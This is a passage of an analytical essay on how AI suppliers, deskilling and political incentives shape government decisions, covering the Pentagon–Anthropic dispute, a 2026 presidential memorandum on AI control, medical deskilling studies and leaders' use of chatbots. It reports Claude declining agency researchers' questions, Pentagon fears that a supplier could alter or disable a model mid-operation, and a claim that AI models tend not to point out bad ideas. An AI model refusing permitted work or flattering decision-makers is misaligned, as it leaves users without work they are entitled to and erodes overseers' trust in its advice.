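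In her account, companies can coerce a government by withdrawing a service or threatening to, influence it by shaping policy and public debate, or offer it incentives. Her main example is Ukraine, which at least 18 American technology companies helped after the Russian invasion, often for free. Elon Musk's Starlink satellites connected Ukrainian troops, though with disruptions at key moments. The service depended heavily on his company's goodwill until the Pentagon signed a contract for it.

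None of her examples shows a company deciding whether a state went to war, since Russia had already invaded Ukraine when the companies stepped in. But they did affect what Ukraine could do next, and a president who might lose communications halfway through an offensive has a reason not to order it.

In another of her examples, Microsoft reportedly blocked the official email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor in May 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on him. If the report is accurate, a smaller state that depends on American suppliers also depends on the American government. Few leaders can avoid this by building their own systems. *When algorithms go to war*, an overview of military technology suppliers by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, treats China as the only state with capacity comparable to that of the United States.

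### The Pentagon and Anthropic

An American president should be less exposed, because American law applies to most of the suppliers. But his government has spent much of 2026 in a dispute with one of them.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and on mass surveillance of Americans. The talks collapsed, and on 3 March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The designation bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Three days earlier, Maven had used Claude to help rank targets in the opening strikes on Iran. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays Al Jazeera, the military had reportedly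 also used Claude in the January operation to capture Maduro.

The Pentagon's main argument is that it can't rely on a tool that may refuse requests. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave the court evidence that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people would die if the model started refusing requests during an operation. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, telling CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic also forbids battlefield management and weapons development. These bans go beyond the two limits at the centre of the talks, but Claude's work in Maven suggests that the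 terms, or their enforcement, allowed some of these uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he feared that the government might use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The company argues that the Pentagon punished it for saying so in public. In August a federal judge in California agreed and struck down a supply chain risk designation that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made under one law.

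He had also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under a second law, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national security work. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that the risk depends on what Anthropic does, not why, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law required malicious intent.

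The ruling doesn't establish that Claude would fail in combat. The court asked only whether Hegseth's finding was reasonable, and it resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery. The judges relied instead on the company's role in training the model and the possibility that it could send updates. Anthropic had since resolved the refusals.

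On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

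The Pentagon is right that a supplier's limits let people outside the chain of command, whom voters can't remove, restrict what an elected president can do. But planners can work around a limit they know about. An officer who knows that Claude won't control an armed drone will use something else, which is much safer than discovering the limit during an operation. The Pentagon's alternative, allowing use for any lawful purpose, leaves the government's own lawyers to decide what is lawful. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, asks in Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* whether the company, the executive, the courts or Congress should set the limits, and he favors Congress.

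### The memorandum of 5 June

Trump responded with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced Joe Biden's policy on AI in national security. He ordered agencies to ensure, through contracts "or other means", that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change a system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers even if its contract forbids it. To prevent this, agencies would need a copy on machines they control. Even then, the rule covers only what happens after delivery, when the company has already trained the model to refuse some requests and to weigh evidence in a certain way. The memorandum also doesn't name who approves updates, so a procurement official could accept one that shifts a system's forecasts without telling anyone who briefs the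 president.

Trump blamed earlier administrations for depending on single vendors, and gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they can quickly adopt the best models from several vendors. The Pentagon had already signed agreements with eight companies for its classified networks in May, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Having several suppliers makes a sudden loss of AI analysis less likely. If three suppliers each had a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in a crisis, for unrelated reasons, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1 per cent. But the reasons may be related, because almost every AI developer relies on computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, as Hammond-Errey notes. A replacement is also of little use to a leader whose staff have never tested it.

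The memorandum also makes commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable". Michael Horowitz, who served in the Pentagon under Biden and co-wrote the aircraft survey described earlier, welcomes this as a continuation of Biden's approach, though he doubts that people will trust this White House to implement it. But officials must answer only for "these obligations", which in context are the rules on free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. A general who gave the president a false AI assessment of a rival's intentions might not have broken any of these rules, though he might be responsible under others.

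Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its directive on autonomous weapons. It doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) apparently still applies. Hegseth issued a plan on 30 September to establish a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The 2023 directive covers functions in weapon systems, so even an on-time update might not have covered the software that informs a president.

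### Who needs whom

These events can be taken as evidence that the state can impose its terms. Hegseth shut a leading AI company out of his department's work, the appeals court let him, and other companies were willing to supply classified networks. In June, Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with any company that repeatedly acts against his policy. According to Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026), OpenAI negotiated the terms on which it entered classified work, so suppliers still have some bargaining power, but they have been warned that they can lose government contracts if they refuse the state's terms.

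Nguyen thinks the US government is in a weak position because it is a large customer for technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, says the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. Trump's memorandum lets agencies keep a banned supplier for up to a year where national security requires it, which suggests that they cannot always manage without one. Horowitz asks what the United States gains by depriving itself of a leading company's talent and technology.

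The government seems able to replace any one supplier but not all of them. Its power over Anthropic depended on other companies selling similar models. It would have much less power if one company's models became far better than the rest, or if all the companies refused the same use.

Replacing a supplier also takes time. More than six months after the designation, Huamani's report on the September ruling said the department could continue removing Claude from Pentagon systems. In a crisis lasting days or weeks, a president will probably have to work with whatever models her staff already use. The prime minister of a smaller country may have no alternative supplier to use as leverage and no domestic court that can bind the suppliers.

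### Judging the output

A leader can control a supplier without knowing whether its system's assessments are right. A president could forbid every unapproved change to a model and still not know why it puts the chance of a bluff at 85 per cent.

Trump's memorandum requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term, but none of the definitions requires that a user be able to find out why a system produced an output. Controllability, for example, means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct it. Staff can check a forecast of fuel use against the fuel gauges a week later, but this kind of monitoring works badly for a judgment about whether an adversary is bluffing, since staff may never learn the answer.

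Steerability, the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards chosen objectives, could make advice worse. A president would want a system that pursues her aims, but if her staff tune it to support her policy, it may stop producing evidence against that policy.

Some of the memorandum's other provisions could help. Trump ordered standard methods for testing national security AI, a test range, and training in what current systems can and can't do. The training is for "relevant personnel", and he didn't specify whether that includes the White House staff who would have to question an assessment. A classified annex may contain more.

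A government with this much leverage could also ask suppliers for terms that would help a leader judge their products, such as notice of every update and the right to keep an old version for comparison. It would then need people to make the comparison. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The auditors found that the Pentagon division that helps teach staff its responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest. They also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use.

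## Loss of expertise in foreign ministries and intelligence agencies

Even if a supplier gives a government notice of every update and a copy of the old model, the government still needs someone who has followed a rival for years to judge which version's estimate of that rival makes more sense.

*AI-Powered Diplomacy* (Slunkin, 2025), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, opens with an imagined crisis in July 2028. Chinese ships blockade a Philippine supply vessel while the American secretary of state is flying to Berlin. Within minutes, a State Department AI system produces a risk assessment and a list of responses. It also flags that Chinese state media haven't mentioned the incident, which leaves room to settle it quietly. The ship is free by the time the secretary lands.

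Suppose an officer who has worked on China for 15 years reads the same assessment. She might remember a case in which Beijing kept quiet because it was still deciding how far to go. She might also notice that the assessment includes nothing from the ship's captain, whom the embassy in Manila could phone. With two colleagues, she could write a different assessment in an afternoon. The secretary could then have a reason to reject the system's preferred response, rather than only a bad feeling about it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, she raises the chance that a leader with no time to investigate is still informed.

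Rival assessments have changed American estimates before. During the Cold War, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment disagreed with the CIA about how much of the Soviet economy went on defence, and the CIA turned out to be wrong. In 1976 a panel of outside experts known as Team B attacked the CIA's estimates of Soviet forces, and the agency eventually revised them. Many of Team B's claims later proved too alarming, but officials at least had two arguments to compare. A second opinion is useful only if the people giving it know the subject and don't need to please the leader. Before the invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon's Office of Special Plans offered an alternative to the CIA's analysis of Saddam Hussein's links with al-Qaeda, and Senator Carl Levin accused it of manipulating intelligence to support the policy.

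### How a ministry runs out of experts

Junior officers learn about a country largely by doing dull work. They read the local press every morning, summarise speeches, and draft notes that a senior colleague corrects. Software now does much of this work well. A ministry that automates it needs fewer juniors, and those it still hires may spend their days approving summaries instead of writing them. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston hospital, calls the same danger among medical students "never-skilling", according to The Week's *'Deskilling'*.

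The loss of expertise is invisible at first. Suppose a ministry recruits four people a year to work on a region, and each spends five years learning and then 20 years as an expert, so the ministry has 20 juniors and 80 experts. It then automates the junior work and recruits one person a year.

| Years after the change | Experts if the ministry never reverses it | Experts if normal recruitment resumes in year 10 |
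|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 |
| 10 | 65 | 65 |
| 15 | 50 | 50 |
| 25 | 20 | 50 |
| 35 | 20 | 80 |

After five years the ministry is saving 15 junior salaries and has as many experts as before, because earlier recruits have kept completing their training. If a minister notices the decline in year 10 and restores recruitment, the number of experts still falls for another five years and doesn't return to 80 until year 35. These numbers are invented. A real ministry could recover sooner by hiring from universities, or do worse if experts left early because the work had become dull.

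*AI's real danger is what it does well*, a Social Europe commentary on European public bodies, suggests that nobody may act in time to prevent the loss of expertise, because the manager who automates a team meets a target and shows a saving in this year's budget, while a later official has to deal with the consequences.

### Staff cuts since 2025

The clearest recent losses of diplomatic expertise have little to do with software. The State Department has cut its staff by 20 per cent, and about a third of American ambassadorships are vacant, according to the Harvard Gazette's *A new diplomacy for 21st century as economic, political, tech power shifts* (2026). Career diplomats made up 70 per cent of ambassadors before 2025 and 17 per cent in August 2026. If the 17 per cent counts only ambassadors in post, career ambassadors lead about one embassy in nine, though career deputies usually run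 the vacant ones.

Nicholas Burns, Joe Biden's ambassador to China, told the Gazette that the level of career appointments was "catastrophically low". Presidents choose their ambassadors, so the fall in these appointments is a political decision. Burns groups it with the dismantling of USAID, the American aid agency, in early 2025, which was also a political decision.

So far, the changes that governments attribute to AI have mostly affected tasks rather than staffing. In Britain, a language model drafts replies to routine consular e-mails about lost passports or marriage documents, and officers approve or edit them. Ukraine's foreign ministry has used an AI-generated spokesperson for consular announcements since 2024. Slunkin, who describes both, doesn't report that either ministry cut posts as a result. He also describes how Kazakhstan's prime minister, Oljas Bektenov, watched a system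 write the minutes of a cabinet meeting and assign the follow-up work, and asked, "So what will we do?" The CIA's planned AI "co-workers" would change how new analysts learn the job, whether or not the agency employs fewer of them.

Staff cuts made for political reasons can still speed up automation. An office that has lost a fifth of its people has a strong reason to let software do the drafting, and relying on software makes the loss harder to reverse.

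### The forecast of a bare minimum

Slunkin, a former diplomat, also writes that AI could reduce the staff of foreign ministries "to a bare minimum within the next fifteen to twenty years". He gives no source for this forecast and doesn't define the minimum, and the views are his own rather than the Belfer Center's. Elsewhere in the report he says that AI is unlikely to replace people in most work before 2040 to 2045, citing a video interview from April 2025. Those dates are fifteen to twenty years after the report's publication, so the forecast may rest on that interview.

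His own report also gives reasons for doubt. People predicted the end of diplomacy when fast internet, social networks and smartphones arrived, but diplomacy survived. He expects negotiation to be the hardest function to automate. He concludes that existing systems for predicting conflict work best when experts check the results, which a ministry with a bare minimum of staff would struggle to do. The dates are little better than a guess. They could be too late if AI improves faster than his source expected, or too early if ministries change more slowly.

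fp21's *Should Diplomats Trust AI?* is a direct reply by Dan Spokojny, whose group works on reforming American foreign policy. He argues that the people who use AI well are those who learned their jobs before it arrived, because they know how to check its work. A ministry therefore needs trained diplomats to use AI safely. But managers may think that software can reproduce a career official's historical knowledge, and so regard that official as the easiest to do without. Political appointees are safer because their job is to decide. Spokojny says this is already happening at the State Department.

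Some of his evidence is weaker than his argument. He cites a 2024 review of many studies in which people working with AI did worse on average, especially on decisions, than the better of the two would have done alone. Where the AI is better, that result is a reason to leave the person out. Several of his complaints about accuracy also concern models that companies have since replaced. His point about training doesn't depend on this evidence, since even a very accurate system needs someone who can recognise its rare mistakes. In *AI Should Assist, Not Replace, U.S. Diplomats*, Siddiqui (2026) draws on more than 20 years in the Foreign Service to argue that software can't replace diplomats on the ground at all.

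### What happened to doctors

The best measurements of lost skill come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, and used it for only some examinations. Budzyń and colleagues compared the examinations that 19 experienced doctors did without the software in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after.

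The drop is probably not chance, since the margin of error puts it between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. But Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study didn't assign doctors to work with or without AI, or record how long they spent looking. More of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often, which should have raised the detection rate. The average number of adenomas found per patient also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that could be chance. Season and the mix of cases could also explain the lower detection rate, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning that found no other direct evidence of deskilling.

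A newer trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

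| | Before AI | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | not part of the comparison | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the software. They seemed to keep a small gain afterwards, but it disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because the doctors who found the most polyps did a larger share of the later examinations. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28 per cent to about 23, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. Learning with the software may even help. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found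 that doctors who had trained with it got better results in later examinations, though they studied only six doctors.

Zhou also cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients with such software and 36.7 per cent without it. A patient may therefore benefit from the software even if the doctor is losing the ability to work without it. Similarly, a president could receive better assessments on average but have a staff less able to find the bad ones.

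### From colonoscopy to intelligence

Analysts, like these doctors, look through a great deal of ordinary material for the few things that matter. But the software in the Polish and Norwegian hospitals only points to a spot, which the doctor must still examine and judge. A system that drafts an assessment does the reading and supplies the conclusion, so its users get less practice. A preliminary study of students' essays may be closer to this case. MIT Sloan reports that 83 per cent of the participants who wrote with ChatGPT couldn't quote a sentence from the essay they had just submitted. Forgetting a sentence isn't the same as losing a skill, but a briefer who can't remember her own paper will struggle to explain the basis for its conclusions to the president.

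A decline would also be harder to notice in a ministry than in a hospital. Laboratories test the tissue that doctors remove, and hospitals keep count, but an analyst may never learn whether a rival was bluffing. Reliably detecting a fall as large as the Polish one requires about 800 scored cases before the change and 800 after it. An office that made 100 checkable forecasts a year would need about 16 years to produce them.

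The medical studies make it plausible that analysts could lose skills, but they do not show how large the loss would be. They test whether trained people lose a skill within months. In a ministry, the greater danger is probably that new staff never acquire the skill, which a three-month study could not detect.

### Whether a government can still learn

Some abilities belong to a government rather than to any one official, such as finding out why a decision went wrong and changing the procedures behind it. Britain did this, imperfectly, after the Iraq war. An inquiry that began in 2009 concluded in 2016 that the government had joined the invasion before exhausting the peaceful options. Officials then reviewed how advice and information reached ministers, and in 2018 the defence ministry issued a handbook that encourages staff at every level to challenge plans.

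Scholars who study decisions to go to war fear that AI will weaken the ability of ministries and agencies to scrutinise intelligence. New systems change how information moves, and for a while nobody may be sure who should review what. Estimates whose reasoning cannot be traced would hamper later inquiries. A ministry that trusts its system may shorten the time for checks and then abolish them, which makes one official's automation bias the policy of the whole ministry. Models trained on past events also favour interpretations that have a precedent. Between 2019 and 2021, an American special forces unit used a system that reportedly predicted insurgent attacks in Afghanistan with 70 per cent accuracy, but records of past attacks would have been little help in predicting how the Taliban would govern after they won.

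This argument is theoretical, and its parts aren't equally strong. Software can keep a full log of what it received and produced, which is more than many inquiries have to work with, although the log won't show why the software produced that output. Ministries also resisted new ideas before they had computers. The abolition of checks is the most worrying part because a run of good results and a tight budget can be enough to cause it, without any technical failure. A minister can reverse it easily, but only while the ministry still employs people who can do the checking.

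### Freeing experts for harder work

Supporters of AI in diplomacy reply that it gives experts time for work that only they can do. With the British consular tool, for example, officers who no longer write letters about lost passports have more time for citizens in prison abroad and for evacuations. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026), the magazine of the American diplomats' association, says that AI can cut several days of analysis to an afternoon. It also cites a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis in which people who used AI reported saving 5.4 per cent of their time.

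That saving is small compared with the recent cuts. If a ministry loses 20 of every 100 staff and the other 80 each save 5.4 per cent of their time, those 80 can do the work of about 85, which makes up for less than a quarter of the loss. Systems have improved and the saving may now be larger, but it gives more time only to the experts the ministry keeps.

AI can also give a ministry knowledge it never had. Croatia's Bilateral Navigator profiles the relationship between any two of 193 countries, more than 18,500 pairs. The Foreign Service Journal describes this as insight usually reserved for major powers. AI could also help preserve knowledge within a ministry, since diplomats change posts every three or four years and take what they know with them. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* suggests that a newcomer could ask an AI agent what her country's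 position was on the last draft of a text and get an answer from the record. In a small state with three people covering a continent, these tools make a leader better able to question what larger allies tell her.

How much expertise a ministry loses by automating a task depends on what its officers learned from doing it. Officers learn a lot about a rival's intentions from reading its newspapers every day for three years but little from answering passport enquiries, so a ministry can safely automate the enquiries. A budget office will see no difference between the two tasks, because the same software saves time on both.

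### Ways to keep the ability

The usual remedy is training. Governments could teach officials how AI systems fail, have them play leaders in simulated crises, and offer a short expert briefing just before any meeting that relies on AI-assisted intelligence. This might help a president ask better questions, but it doesn't teach knowledge of particular countries, such as how Iranian officials talk when they are afraid. Training can also make people too confident that they will spot errors.

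A government can also give some people the job of disagreeing. Britain's defence ministry set up an office in 2022 to test its assumptions with war games and red teams, which are groups assigned to attack a plan. Officials ignore a red team that is too remote from them and absorb one that is too close. Red teams also need members who know the subject, so they depend on the same supply of experts as everyone else. Allies with their own analysts can provide another check, but a weaker one if they use the same AI models.

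Britain has also run a forecasting tournament, Cosmic Bazaar, in which 1,300 civil servants answered questions such as whether China would invade Taiwan. A tournament of that size could produce enough scored forecasts to reveal a decline in skill if some participants worked without AI.

Analysts may also keep more of their expertise if they work before the software does. An American intelligence research agency is developing a system that reads an analyst's draft, points out weak reasoning and suggests evidence the analyst has missed. Because the analyst writes first, she still practices forming her own judgments, and the leader gets a judgment that didn't begin with the model.

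Since the Polish study, experts have also called for doctors to practise regularly without AI, according to The Decoder. Ministries could do the same by having each office write some of its assessments without the software and compare the results. This takes staff time, which a department that has just lost a fifth of its people will find hard to spare.

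## Why leaders embrace or resist AI advice

Having some of a ministry's analysts work without software helps only if the leader wants to read their analysis. Leaders have reasons to want or avoid AI advice that have little to do with its accuracy.

Several of these reasons appeared in South Korea in October 2026. President Lee Jae Myung wanted the heads of the Prosecution Service and of a new agency for serious crimes to attend cabinet meetings. His opponents objected that either body might have to investigate him or his ministers. On 21 October he posted an answer from Google's chatbot on social media, under the heading "I asked Gemini". The answer described the objection as sophistry that denied the president's legal power to supervise the government, according to Segye Ilbo's *李 “제미나이에 물어보니 위헌적 억지”* (2026).

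Opposition politicians then asked Gemini their own questions. One told a parliamentary audit that, according to Gemini, regular attendance was inappropriate. Another asked about Lee's corruption trials, which have been on hold since he took office, and said it answered that of course they should resume. A third asked why the country didn't "just replace the president with Gemini". Lee replied that he had cited Gemini to show that his critics had their facts wrong, not because he lacked the answer, according to The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (2026).

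Lee wanted backing that looked neutral, but he lost it almost immediately because anyone with a phone could ask the same chatbot a different question. His dispute was only over cabinet seats. In a crisis, a president who cited a classified system as the reason for raising an alert would be harder to challenge, because opponents couldn't question the system themselves.

### The tariff formula

A leader might also use a chatbot's answer without telling anyone. On 2 April 2025 Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. Observers soon worked out that his officials had set each country's rate by dividing America's goods trade deficit with that country by American goods imports from it and halving the result, with a minimum of 10 per cent. In 2024 the United States imported about $439 billion of goods from China and exported about $144 billion to it. The deficit of $295 billion is 67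 per cent of the imports, and half of that rounds to 34 per cent, the rate Trump announced for China.

Several chatbots gave the same formula when people asked them how to solve trade deficits. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, suggests that the administration applied such an answer and ignored the chatbots' warnings that the formula was simplistic and risky. AlgorithmWatch admits that nobody can prove this. The people who ran the tests already knew which formula they were looking for, and an aide could have devised it without a chatbot. A dated record of an official's question to a chatbot would be much better evidence, but none is publicly known.

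Even if the claim is true, the chatbot only supplied a number for a policy Trump had favoured since the 1980s. Governments can also make a choice look like a calculation without AI. The version of the formula that his trade office published also contained two Greek letters, with values of 4 and 0.25. Their product is 1, so they made the formula look more scientific without changing the result.

### Sharing the blame

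The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians may care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters react more strongly to bad outcomes than to good ones. *Bespoke scapegoats* (2023), which applies this idea to scientific advisers during the Covid-19 pandemic, cites his observation that politicians often hand over decisions to avoid blame, even though they lose discretion by doing so. For example, pensions that rise automatically with prices spare legislators an awkward vote every year.

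Citing an AI recommendation can protect a leader from blame for a failure, but it can also reduce her credit for a success. Suppose, for illustration, that a success gains her one point of popularity, a failure loses her three, and citing the AI halves both. If her chance of success is 60 per cent, she can expect to lose 0.6 points by acting alone (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3) and 0.3 by citing the AI. If her chance is 80 per cent, she can expect to gain 0.2 points alone and 0.1 with the AI. She does better by citing the AI whenever her chance of success is below 75 per cent. She would therefore cite AI mostly on the decisions she is least sure about, such as those that depend on whether a rival is bluffing, and AI has the weakest record on these.

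Software also has an advantage over human scapegoats. *Bespoke scapegoats* describes how experts can "bite back" when politicians blame them, for instance by telling reporters that the minister ignored their warnings. Leaders don't run that risk with a chatbot, but its supplier can publicly dispute the blame, as Palantir did after the strike on the school in Minab, and a log of the leader's questions could embarrass her more than any interview.

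### How the public judges leaders who use AI

AI advice gives leaders political cover only if voters accept it as an excuse. Political scientists tested this on 4,188 Americans with a story about a judge who gives a repeat drunk driver probation, after which the driver kills a pedestrian. Depending on the group, respondents read that the judge had decided alone, had followed an algorithm that recommended probation, or had overruled one that recommended prison. They then rated how much blame the judge deserved.

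In the first two samples, judges who followed the algorithm received about 9 per cent more blame than judges who decided alone, and judges who overruled it received about 6 per cent more. Respondents blamed the algorithm too, but that didn't reduce the blame they put on the judge. The differences in a third sample were in the same direction but smaller, and could be due to chance. Many respondents thought a judge who followed the algorithm should have relied more on her own judgment, and they blamed her more.

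The results also give leaders little reason to fear overruling a machine, since the difference in blame between following and overruling it could be chance. But when the judge overruled the algorithm, respondents with the most trust in experts blamed her about a third more than those with the least. A president whose supporters trust experts may therefore have more reason to follow AI advice than one whose supporters distrust them.

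A judge's sentence is a weak stand-in for a decision on war, and the story covered only one kind of mistake, equivalent to a president dismissing a warning that turned out to be true. The experiments didn't cover the opposite mistake, starting a war because of a false warning. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on military AI, but the person respondents could blame was a drone operator rather than a leader.

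*Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) cites research in which people were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated by age, race or gender than when a human did. Leaders might therefore face less anger if they let software act by itself, but this may not hold if they take its advice and sign the order themselves.

Surveys suggest that people want politicians to use AI only as an assistant. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79 per cent of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with almost no difference between the parties. In *Democracy by algorithm*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan and found more support for AI that helps members of parliament decide than for AI that decides instead of them. In Britain, 80 per cent opposed letting AI decide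 instead, according to Pressat's *As the UK government expands its use of AI*. Leaders who take AI advice therefore have good reason to describe it as help, whatever part it played in the decision.

### Getting past the officials

Some leaders may trust software more than their staff. Before he took office, Lee said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research and data analysis, according to The Business Times' *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*. During the Gemini dispute, one opposition politician asked whether Lee's aides had left him alone with a chat window.

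Presidents normally need thousands of officials to tell them what is happening in their governments. Software can now do some of that work. FBI algorithms already rate thousands of tip-line calls a day for threat and credibility, according to LawAI, which studies law and AI. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) expects presidents to get their own model, built around the Oval Office, and thinks it could change how they make decisions and weaken the constitutional limits on their power.

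Speed also makes AI advice appealing to leaders. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal, who studies conflict at Tufts University, reports asking Anthropic's Claude to write a memo to Trump from his national security adviser on the risks of attacking Iran. Claude produced it in about four minutes. A president who suspects that an agency is stalling, or slanting its advice to serve its own interests, could have a competing analysis before the meeting ended.

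But officials also tell a president when an idea is bad. Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, said in 2026 that if he ran the council now he would use AI instead of hiring 20 economists. After criticism, he allowed for a small staff. In Mint's *AI advising the White House?*, a former staff economist replies that the council's most important job is to stop bad ideas, and that AI models tend not to point them out. She cites a memo that the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote there in the 1960s, opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with an atomic bomb. Arrow considered the memo the most valuable thing he ever did.

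She has a stake in the council's jobs, and a model would probably object to that particular plan. Her stronger point is that career economists on loan from other agencies objected more often than political appointees did, because they had less to lose. A leader who wants to get rid of such dissenters can use AI as a pretext. Salvaggio (2025) calls AI "a technology for manufacturing excuses" in *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, written while Elon Musk's efficiency team was cutting American agencies. If he is right, the software can be useful to a leader even if it works badly, because its promise is enough to justify dismissing people.

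### What a leader risks by asking

De Waal's memo also shows why a leader might prefer not to ask for AI advice. He told Claude to use only material that was public by 26 February 2026, two days before the attack. Claude estimated the chance of a rapid Iranian collapse at 10 to 15 per cent, of a prolonged regional war at 40 to 50 per cent, and of a stalemate that strengthened the hardliners at 35 to 45 per cent. It predicted that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear.

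This is weak evidence that Claude would have been a good adviser in February. De Waal knew how the war had gone when he wrote the question, and he asked specifically about killing the Supreme Leader and about Iranian retaliation. He checked the dates of Claude's sources, but later events might still have been in its training data. However good the forecast was, opponents and later inquiries could have quoted such a memo against Trump if it had reached him on 27 February. A human adviser can give the same warning in conversation and leave no record, but a chatbot's warning is written down from the start.

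Ministers behave as if they have noticed this problem. Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends an hour or two a day structuring his thoughts with Claude. When AlgorithmWatch filed a freedom of information request for his prompts, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. In Britain, *New Scientist* obtained seven of the technology secretary's ChatGPT questions, including one about which podcasts he should appear on. The government rejected later requests for longer lists as "vexatious".

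Leaders who admit to using AI can also face criticism. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he used AI tools "quite often" for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether his government should "think the complete opposite" (Thanh Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). Virginia Dignum, who teaches responsible AI at Umeå University, objected that Swedes "didn't vote for ChatGPT". She feared that relying on AI for simple things would make him overconfident in it. Another newspaper accused him of falling for the technology oligarchs' "AI psychosis". His spokesman had to assure the public that no sensitive information went into the chatbots.

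Kristersson's use of AI sounds sensible, since asking for the opposite view is a good way to find flaws in a plan. But asking made him look weak, and he had to answer questions about leaks that he could have avoided by keeping quiet. The next prime minister to consult a chatbot may well decide not to mention it.

Fear of foreign influence is another reason to hesitate, and Germany's guidelines for federal officials include avoiding dependence on American companies. By October 2025 Britain, by contrast, was closing its own tool, Redbox, which had more than 6,000 users, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become freely available to many departments.

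### Elected leaders and personal rulers

Elected leaders who face a hostile press have strong reasons to want AI advice as cover and to hide that they used it. After a failure, journalists look for someone to blame, but they will also mock a leader who points to a chatbot. A leader in this position will probably consult AI privately and present its conclusions as her own, which leaves voters worse informed than Lee's post did.

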